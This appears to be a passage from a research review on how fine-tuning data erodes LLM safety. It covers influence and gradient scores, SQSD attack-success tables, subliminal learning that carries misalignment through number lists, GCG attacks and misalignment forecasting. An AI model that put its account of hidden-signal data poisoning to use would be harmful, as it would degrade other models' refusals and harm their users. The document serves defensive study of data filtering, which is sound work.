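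Khaddaj and colleagues also checked scores for individual examples, this time on image classifiers. They added up the influence scores of the images in a random subset and compared the sum with a large network's actual loss after training on that subset. On ImageNet, the rank correlation was about 0.21 with the large network's own scores and 0.19 with scores from networks 1,000 times smaller. The small networks' scores therefore predicted the loss almost as well as the large network's own, but both predictions were weak. They attribute the low correlations to weak scoring methods and to randomness in training.

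These results are encouraging for choosing data that makes a model more capable. They are weaker evidence about refusals, because the models started from random weights and had no safety training to lose. Two chat models can differ in how their developers taught them to refuse as well as in size, so an example that disrupts one model's refusals may not affect the other's.

### Eleven models and the same bad advice

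Paulo and colleagues tested transfer on models that did have earlier training that fine-tuning could undo. They fine-tuned eleven OLMo, Qwen and Llama models, with between about 1 billion and 14 billion parameters, on the same three sets of bad advice, and all eleven became misaligned. They scored the examples separately for each model, using gradient cosine similarity. For every model, deleting the highest-scoring fifth of the examples left less misalignment than deleting the lowest-scoring fifth. Each model's scores were therefore informative for that model, but this result does not show whether the models agreed on which examples to delete.

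Different models' scores agreed only partly. On the car advice, most pairs of models had rank correlations between 0.3 and 0.6. The correlations varied more on the career and education advice, and some were negative, particularly on education when one of the models was a small Llama. Random variation can't explain all of this disagreement, since two seeds of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. A standard correction for noise divides the correlation between models by the correlation between seeds. With 0.8 for the seeds, it raises 0.3 to 0.38 and 0.6 to 0.75, still well short of full agreement.

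When two models' scores are only moderately correlated, they select many different examples for deletion. If the scores follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.6 means that about half of the examples in one model's top fifth are also in the other's. At a correlation of 0.3, the overlap is about a third, compared with 20% for two random fifths. A negative correlation is worse than none, because the developer would tend to delete the examples that matter least to the model being trained. In the career-advice experiment on OLMo, deleting such examples increased the misalignment.

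Low agreement doesn't prove that the models respond differently, because nobody knows the true influence of each example and the scores could be wrong in different ways. Paulo and colleagues therefore retrained OLMo 3 7B after deleting examples by other models' scores. Using scores from Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B changed misalignment in the intended direction, but OLMo's own scores were generally better for both reducing and increasing it. The same was true of each model's own scores when they retrained Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B.

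The results don't support treating a smaller model from the same family as a safe source of scores. Some of the best borrowed scores for Qwen and Llama models came from a different family. Within Qwen 2.5, the 3B model's scores worked best on the 7B model, and vice versa. The 14B model's scores also worked best on the 7B, but the gap between deleting the top and bottom fifths was only half as large as with the 7B model's own scores. Scores that transfer well in one direction may also transfer badly in the other, and Paulo and colleagues found no simple relationship between transfer and model size.

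### Risk scores for ordinary data

Wang and colleagues got more encouraging results with SQSD, which scores an example by whether it moves the weights towards a harmful model or a safe one. They computed the scores on one model, divided Alpaca or Dolly into five ranked groups of 1,000 examples, and fine-tuned a different model on each group. In one further test, they kept the same model but computed the scores with LoRA and then used full fine-tuning. These are the attack success rates, with results from the models' own scores where Wang and colleagues report them for the same data:

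| Scores from | Model fine-tuned | Data | Top group | Second | Third | Fourth | Bottom group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Alpaca | 42.5% | 27.3% | 6.5% | 3.8% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-8B (own) | Qwen3-8B | Alpaca | 50.9% | 19.1% | 18.7% | 7.3% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Dolly | 79.6% | 71.1% | 33.6% | 28.4% | 28.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (own) | Llama-3.1-8B | Dolly | 79.8% | 57.3% | 37.5% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
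| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Dolly | 55.1% | 22.2% | 9.8% | 9.8% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Dolly | 28.9% | 9.8% | 8.0% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-8B with LoRA | Qwen3-8B, full fine-tuning | Dolly | 10.7% | 7.8% | 5.3% | 3.8% | 2.5% |

With borrowed scores, the rate never rose from one group to the next in any of the five tests, although two groups tied on the 14B model. A pattern this consistent is unlikely to be luck. The results for the 14B and 32B models matter most in practice because a small model scored data for a larger one, which is the case developers care about. Guan and colleagues, who studied the problem from an attacker's side, likewise reported that benign data selections that damaged one model generally damaged others.

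Scores from the other model still separated the top and bottom groups less well than a model's own scores did. On Qwen, the gap between the groups was 40.9 percentage points with Llama's scores and 47.6 with Qwen's own. On Llama, it was 51.6 points with Qwen's scores and 75.1 with Llama's own. Nearly all of the difference on Llama came from the bottom group, the data ranked safest. The top group did as much damage with either set of scores, but a developer who used Qwen's scores to find the safest data for Llama would have ended up with a model that answered 28.0% of the harmful questions, compared with 4.7% using Llama's own scores.

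Some of the risk can be detected from text alone, so it is hard to judge how much of this success is due to SQSD. The study's reward model uses only the text, so it ranks the examples identically for every model. Its gap was 43.8 points on Qwen with Alpaca and 47.5 on Llama with Dolly, about the same as SQSD's gaps with borrowed scores. The borrowed SQSD scores ordered the groups in between better, but a developer who can't compute scores on the target model should probably try a text classifier before running SQSD on a stand-in model.

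Wang and colleagues tested each transfer on only one dataset, with one fine-tuning run per group, and don't report how the 14B and 32B models would have done with their own scores or after training on random examples. With full fine-tuning, neighboring groups differed by 7 to 16 answers out of 550, so the overall trend is more convincing than any single step. The same top group that took Qwen3-8B to 71.3% with LoRA took it to only 10.7% with full fine-tuning, which used a learning rate ten times smaller. Because the amount of damage changed even though the groups kept their order, a cut-off chosen in one setting could be much too strict or too lax in another.

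### Why the two sets of results differ

Part of the conflict comes from what the two teams measured. A ranked-subset test with five large groups is easy to pass with a mediocre ranking. Suppose that two models' scores follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5. If a developer sorts the examples into fifths by the borrowed score, the target model's own scores for the five groups average out as follows, in standard deviations from the mean:

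| Ranking | Top fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Bottom fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own scores | +1.40 | +0.53 | 0 | −0.53 | −1.40 |
| Borrowed scores | +0.70 | +0.27 | 0 | −0.27 | −0.70 |

The borrowed ranking puts all five groups in the right order, although the two models' top fifths would have less than half of their examples in common. A steady fall in the attack success rate therefore shows that two models agree to some extent, but it doesn't show that they agree about the worst examples. Wang and colleagues don't report rank correlations between models, and their correlations may be no higher than those Paulo and colleagues found. In both studies, borrowed scores kept a good part of the gap between the top and bottom of the ranking. SQSD kept 86% of the gap when scores were borrowed in one direction and 69% in the other.

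The data also differed. Alpaca and Dolly mix examples that do a lot of damage with examples that do almost none, and some of that difference is visible in the text, so two models' scores can easily agree on it. In the bad-advice datasets every reply is bad, so the ranking depends on finer differences in how each model responds. Correlations generally fall when the range of cases narrows.

The choice of target may also have contributed. Wang and colleagues used the same harmful answers to define danger for every model. Paulo and colleagues built each target gradient from a misaligned model's answers, and two misaligned models may misbehave in different ways. If so, the two models' scores would disagree partly because their targets differed. Researchers could check this by using the same good and bad answers as the target for all the models. They could also run each team's score on the other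 team's data to see whether the score or the data matters more.

None of these experiments tests whether gradient length on one chat model predicts damage in another, and Kwok and colleagues' results suggest caution about assuming it does. Similar rankings from two models wouldn't be enough to show it, because both rankings could simply favor short replies.

### Data that affects only related models

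The same data can change one model a great deal and another hardly at all. Cloud and colleagues reported such a case in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The experimenters tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls and ask it to continue short lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything else and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student never sees the instruction about owls, but it often starts to name the owl as its favorite animal.

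Cloud and colleagues found that a teacher model can pass traits, including misalignment, to a student trained on lists of numbers the teacher generated, but that this largely required both models to start from the same weights. A harm classifier has nothing to flag in such a list, and scores from a model with different starting weights could easily miss the effect because that model may hardly respond to the numbers.

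*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. The instruction to love owls acts roughly like a fixed direction added to the teacher's hidden states, and the student learns this direction from the numbers. In tests with ten traits, adding such a direction to a model lowered its loss most reliably on text the same model wrote. Part of the direction therefore seems specific to the model, which would explain why other models learn less from the text.

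Later work has weakened the claim about a shared base but not overturned it. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned two models on the same million number sequences, which Qwen2.5-7B had written after being told to love cats. The Qwen student then named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on training settings. A Llama-3.1-8B student did so in a few percent of its answers, up from none of 1,000 before training. The trait crossed between model families, but only weakly, and each setting was run only once.

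Traits pass between model families more easily in ordinary prose. In a variant called phantom transfer, the teacher answers everyday instructions, and the experimenters remove every answer that seems to hint at the teacher's preference. Students from other families can still pick up the preference. However, the filtered text still contained faint clues. When the preference was for Catholicism, about one answer in 200 used a word such as "grace" or "reverence". Feng and colleagues had a second model judge the data, and it rejected about half of the answers with such words but only 2% of the others. Students trained on the answers this model kept named Catholicism about half as often. Traits may therefore pass between families mostly through meaning that a careful reader could find, much as the reward model's text-only ranking worked on both Qwen and Llama.

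The training method also affects whether a student picks up the preference. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argued that the effect depends on LoRA, but Feng and colleagues found that full fine-tuning also passed on the preference when they used 500,000 sequences. With 25,800 sequences, a fully fine-tuned student named the cat 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student trained with the smallest possible LoRA matrices. A dataset can thus look harmless under one training method and strongly change the same model under another. SQSD's ranking held when training switched from LoRA to full fine-tuning, but this was tested on only one model and one dataset.

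Most of this research concerns preferences, such as favorite animals, rather than refusals, and it uses data that a model wrote for the experiments. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) studies how 30 traits affect one another, but only in teachers and students that start from the same checkpoint. This research doesn't establish that Dolly, which people wrote, contains such hidden signals. The risk is more plausible for the many fine-tuning datasets whose replies come from another language model.

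Two models can also belong to the same family without sharing a base. Qwen 2.5 3B and Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, have different numbers of weights, so they can't have started from the same ones. This may be why Paulo and colleagues found no clear advantage for scores from the same family. A stand-in that shares the target's base, such as another chat model built on it, might respond to the data more similarly, but it would be just as large, so it would save no compute. For a closed model, outsiders usually don't have the base weights either.

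## What filtering by score can do to preserve safety

Suppose a developer scores 10,000 fine-tuning examples and deletes the half with the higher scores. When Kwok and colleagues cut image datasets in half this way, scoring the images a second time moved 5% to 20% of them to the other side of the cut. If scores for language-model data vary as much, a second scoring would move 500 to 2,000 of the developer's examples. Each scoring deletes 5,000 examples, so half of the moves would go each way, and the second filter would keep 250 to 1,000 examples that the first deleted.

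When two scorings disagree about an example, one of them is wrong. If they disagree about 2,000 examples, they average at least 1,000 mistakes each, and more if they share any mistakes.

### When a small remainder does damage

Suppose that 600 of the 10,000 examples seriously weaken refusals, that the first scoring puts all 600 in the deleted half, and that they switch halves as often as other examples do. Filtering by the second scoring would then miss 30 to 120 of them. It would still delete 80% to 95% of the damaging examples, but also more than 4,400 harmless ones.

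The effect of 120 damaging examples depends on the other 4,880 in the training set. In Rosser and Lee's financial mixture, the LLM judge left 163 risky documents among 6,000 (2.7%), and the retrained model gave no misaligned answers. But Paulo and colleagues found that 295 pieces of bad career advice were enough to misalign a model trained on nothing else. Since the numbers of bad examples are similar, much of the difference probably comes from the harmless chat mixed in with the risky documents.

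No study found so far measures this dilution directly. The closest evidence comes from *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), in which Chen, Lee and colleagues mixed sycophantic business advice into UltraChat, a public collection of ordinary conversations. They counted how often fine-tuning clearly increased some kind of misbehavior. This rate rose only slightly as the share of sycophantic advice went from 0% to 50%, so by that measure even a perfect filter for such advice would have prevented few of the failures. But the count doesn't reflect how large each increase was. When they measured the size of the increases with 10% sycophantic advice, filtering reduced the added misbehavior by 26% on one model and 59% on another.

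Dilution is less promising for benign fine-tuning, because the ordinary data that would dilute the damaging examples can weaken refusals too. A developer who mixes 120 damaging examples with thousands of Alpaca examples may end up with a less safe model. Adding examples of refusals should work better. Guo and colleagues needed only ten safety examples to bring an attack success rate from 75% back to zero.

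### Testing a filter

A developer can't read the error rate of a filter off the scores, so the filter needs a trial on the actual dataset and model. Earlier results suggest the following procedure:

1. Score the examples with the model that will train on them. Scores from other models generally worked less well when Paulo and colleagues retrained OLMo, Qwen and Llama.
2. Average the scores over several runs, since the rankings vary by chance. Gradient length at the starting weights is an exception under full fine-tuning, because every run gives the same value.
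3. Compare examples with answers of similar length, and also try a filter that uses only length. The large-gradient answers in the experiment by Bach and colleagues were about a fifth as long as those near the median, so length could explain their result.
4. Delete the same number of examples at random, with a new random selection for each run. Training on less data can itself reduce the damage.
5. Retrain every version with several seeds. In the noisiest case that Fraser and colleagues reported, the share of harmful answers varied by nine points between seeds.
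6. Test safety on questions that had no role in computing the scores or choosing the settings. Wang and colleagues changed their starting weights in some settings after seeing that the ranking had failed, which makes a score look more reliable than it is.
7. Measure task performance on held-out questions, and check whether the model refuses harmless requests. Training on the smallest gradients preserved safety best in Bach and colleagues' experiments but lowered task scores, and filtering preference data made OLMo 2 refuse slightly more harmless requests.

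Holding back safety questions may not weaken the scores much. Paulo and colleagues built their target from only half of their 44 questions and got about the same filtering results. However, they tested on all 44, so they had also used half of the test questions to compute the scores.

The random comparison can reverse a conclusion. Chen and colleagues used a language model to remove 244 of 1,000 UltraChat conversations, guided by forecasts of which kinds of misbehavior the data would cause. They first compared the filter with deleting a random half of the data, and the filter looked better on all four models. They then deleted exactly 244 conversations at random. The table gives the increase in how often each model chose a misaligned answer to multiple-choice questions, in percentage points:

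| Model | No deletion | 244 deleted by the filter | 244 deleted at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.02 or less | 0.02 or less | 0.02 or less |

The filter did better than random deletion on two models and worse on GPT-4.1. On Qwen3.5-4B, deleting random conversations doubled the misalignment, a larger change than the filter's benefit. Chance differences between training runs could easily be that large, and the study's error bars account only for variation from the choice of test questions.

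The measured benefit of filtering also depends on the kind of safety test. Chen and colleagues also ran 1,500 long conversations with each version of GPT-4.1, using Petri, a tool in which one model probes another and a third grades the result. On a scale from 1 to 10, concerning behavior rose by 0.09 after training on the filtered data and by 0.13 after training on all the data, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate run with conversations of up to ten turns, the filtered version did no better than the unfiltered one.

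The full procedure takes at least 20 fine-tuning runs, with five seeds for each of four versions of the dataset: all data, the score's filter, a length filter and random deletion. With seed-to-seed variation of about four points, it could reliably detect a benefit of seven or eight points, but not one of two or three. The procedure is far too much work for someone who will fine-tune a small model once. It makes more sense for a company that reuses one dataset for many models, although the company would still have to compute new scores for each model in the first step.

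### What the methods need

Bach and colleagues report that their filter lengthened training by 51%, even though the model trained on only a fifth of each batch. The filter's main practical advantage is that it needs no examples of harmful or safe behavior, while most alternatives require defining the damage first.

Reddy and colleagues tested their four-block shortcut on mathematics by checking how well the scores predicted which test problems a model would newly solve after training. Using four blocks took 91.5% less time than using the whole network and gave a modest AUC of 0.684. Two blocks gave 0.65, and six or eight added little beyond four. The results on mathematics may not show which blocks matter for refusals.

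Methods based on hidden states don't use gradients. *DataShield* (2026) finds a direction in the hidden states that separates compliant answers from refusals, then scores each example by how far it shifts along that direction. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples left models safer than they were before fine-tuning. This shows that the score can find safe data, but the experiment didn't test deleting the highest-scoring examples from a full dataset.

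| Method | Main computation | Reference data |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-length filter (Bach and colleagues) | 51% more training time | None |
| Last-four-block gradients (Reddy and colleagues) | About an hour on eight H100 GPUs for 939,343 examples | Unsafe answers |
| SQSD (Wang and colleagues) | A gradient per example, two reference models and a long pilot run | Harmful answers and safety comparisons |
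| EK-FAC influence (Paulo and colleagues) | A gradient per example, a curvature estimate and a first fine-tuning run | Test questions and graded answers |
| Hidden-state scores and probes | One or two forward passes per example | Usually safe and unsafe answers |
| LLM judge | One reading per example | A description of the behavior |

Probes need only a forward pass, which takes roughly a third of the computation of a full training step, so they usually require less than gradients do. An LLM judge needs no access to the model's weights, but a large judge can use more computation per example than a gradient from a small model. Judges and probes did better than EK-FAC on Rosser and Lee's financial mixture, where the bad documents were easy to recognize. It makes sense to try them first and to compute gradients only if they fail.

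### Judging the whole dataset

A developer choosing between datasets may not need to score individual examples. Chen and colleagues tried to forecast whether fine-tuning a model on a dataset would increase a specific kind of misbehavior, such as deception or sycophancy. Their benchmark has more than 5,000 of these forecasting questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehavior.

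Their forecaster works in three stages. A language model samples 100 to 200 of a dataset's 1,000 examples and writes a short report on any patterns that could corrupt a model. A second language model reads the report and rates how coherently the data push towards each kind of misbehavior. A simple statistical model then turns the ratings into a probability:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ)

s = −1.97 + 0.96a − 0.50c + 2.40m − 0.19r

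Here a is how often this misbehavior appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs, c is the dataset's rating for it, m is the dataset's highest rating for any misbehavior, and r is how often the model already misbehaves this way. All four are measured in standard deviations from the average. An average case gets a probability of 12%, and raising both c and m by one standard deviation increases it to 48%. Because c and m are almost perfectly correlated, and dropping c leaves the accuracy unchanged, the negative weight on c doesn't mean that coherent bad data are safer.

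Chen and colleagues tested the forecaster on 426 cases that involved new datasets and the five strongest models. Misbehavior had emerged in 22% of them. These are the AUCs, where 0.5 is chance:

| Forecaster | AUC |
|---|---|
| Target model forecasting its own behavior | 0.448 |
| Best language model given only a prompt | 0.653 |
| Open model fine-tuned to forecast | 0.682 |
| Past frequency of the misbehavior alone | 0.713 |
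| Language models shown results from weaker models | 0.72 to 0.76 |
| The three-stage forecaster | 0.801 |

Past frequency does well only because some kinds of misbehavior are more common than others. It can't rank two datasets for the same misbehavior, which the full forecaster does with an AUC of about 0.79.

The forecaster was right 69.7% of the time on a version of the test with equal numbers of positive and negative cases. If it is equally accurate on both kinds of case, then at the usual rate of 22 real problems per 100 cases, it would catch about 15 of the 22 and raise about 24 false alarms. That accuracy is good enough to decide which datasets deserve a closer look, but a developer shouldn't approve a dataset on the forecast alone.

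The benchmark can also miss harm from benign fine-tuning. An increase counts only if it exceeds the drift that six harmless question-and-answer datasets cause in the same model, so a dataset that weakens a model as much as harmless data normally does would count as safe. Only r depends on the model, so the forecaster is nearly the same for every model and mostly estimates how hazardous a dataset is in general.

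In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested their suspicion that refusals are more fragile when the safety training data resemble the later fine-tuning data. They safety-trained a base version of Llama-2-7B on the examples most similar to an ordinary dataset used for later fine-tuning, the least similar ones or a random selection. They measured similarity as the cosine between hidden states, computed with a model that had no safety training.

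They then fine-tuned each model on Alpaca or on SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with summaries. In some runs they also mixed in safety examples, equal to 3% of the dataset. These are the shares of harmful requests that received harmful answers, for models with 5,000 examples of safety training:

| Fine-tuning data | Safety examples added | Most similar safety training | Random | Least similar |
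|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | None | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Alpaca | 3% | 27.7% | 23.0% | 17.3% |
| SAMSum | None | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% |
| SAMSum | 3% | 4.3% | 3.3% | 2.0% |

All of these models started at about 7%. Less similar safety data helped in every row, and the largest gap with benign fine-tuning data was 10.3 points. But when Hsiung and colleagues fine-tuned on 100 openly harmful examples, the model with the least similar safety data did slightly worse than the one with the most similar.

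Adding safety examples made a much bigger difference than choosing dissimilar safety data. On SAMSum, adding them reduced harmful answers by more than 30 points in every column. General answer quality changed little on Alpaca, but Hsiung and colleagues didn't test whether the models refused more harmless requests.

*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* suggests that a company offering fine-tuning could compare a customer's data with the safety data used to train several models, then fine-tune the model whose safety data is least similar. The proposal is untested, and outsiders rarely have the safety data. Another version of the paper also notes that calculating similarity takes a lot of computation at scale and that the results may depend on which layer supplies the hidden states.

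The finding seems to conflict with LARF, which treats resemblance to refusals as a sign that an example is safe, but the two may measure different kinds of resemblance. A model without safety training probably groups texts by subject and format, while LARF uses a layer that strongly affects whether a model refuses. A dataset could therefore resemble the safety data in format without teaching the model to refuse.

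### Filtering alongside other safeguards

The best argument for filtering ordinary data comes from Reddy and colleagues. They took Tulu 3, a public dataset for training assistants, and removed the 20% of examples (about 188,000) whose gradients most resembled those of unsafe answers. Training on the filtered dataset, SafeTulu, reduced the success rate of an attack called GCG, which adds a computer-generated string to a harmful request, by up to 22% compared with ordinary training. Their filter worked better than an LLM judge or He and colleagues' gradient score, and it helped Qwen, Llama and Olmo models while largely preserving their abilities.

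The 22% includes any benefit of training on less data, so the gain over random deletion may be smaller. Even so, the filter removed examples that a person would have little reason to suspect, such as failed attempts to use software tools and arithmetic word problems. Finding such examples can be useful even when the filter's ranking is noisy. If the highest-scoring examples have something in common, the developer can investigate that pattern and fix its source.

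Constraints on training don't depend on identifying which examples erode alignment. Bach and colleagues compared their filter with three such constraints in their four-task experiment. A KL penalty, which penalizes outputs that diverge from the original model's, lengthened training by 42% and barely helped. Elastic weight consolidation, which resists changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, reduced Qwen2.5's attack success rate from 36.7% to 17.4% but Llama's only from 44.2% to 40.2%.

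O-LoRA, which restricts the direction of each task's weight changes, did much better than the filter, reaching 16.5% on Qwen2.5 and 23.3% on Llama, against 10.2% and 18.3%. It lengthened training by only 3%. Its average task score was five points lower than the filter's on Qwen2.5 but 1.5 points higher on Llama. Bach and colleagues suggest combining the two methods but didn't test this. Hsiung and colleagues' results give some reason for optimism, since safety examples and dissimilar safety training reduced harm more together than either alone.

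It makes sense for most developers to start with the measures that take the least work: mixing a few percent of safety examples into the data, using a constraint such as O-LoRA, and testing the finished model for both harmful answers and needless refusals. Filtering is worth adding when the dataset will be reused, or when small random samples differ widely in how much damage they do. The finished model needs the same tests after filtering, because filtering by a ranking that is wrong for that model can remove the examples that were protecting it.
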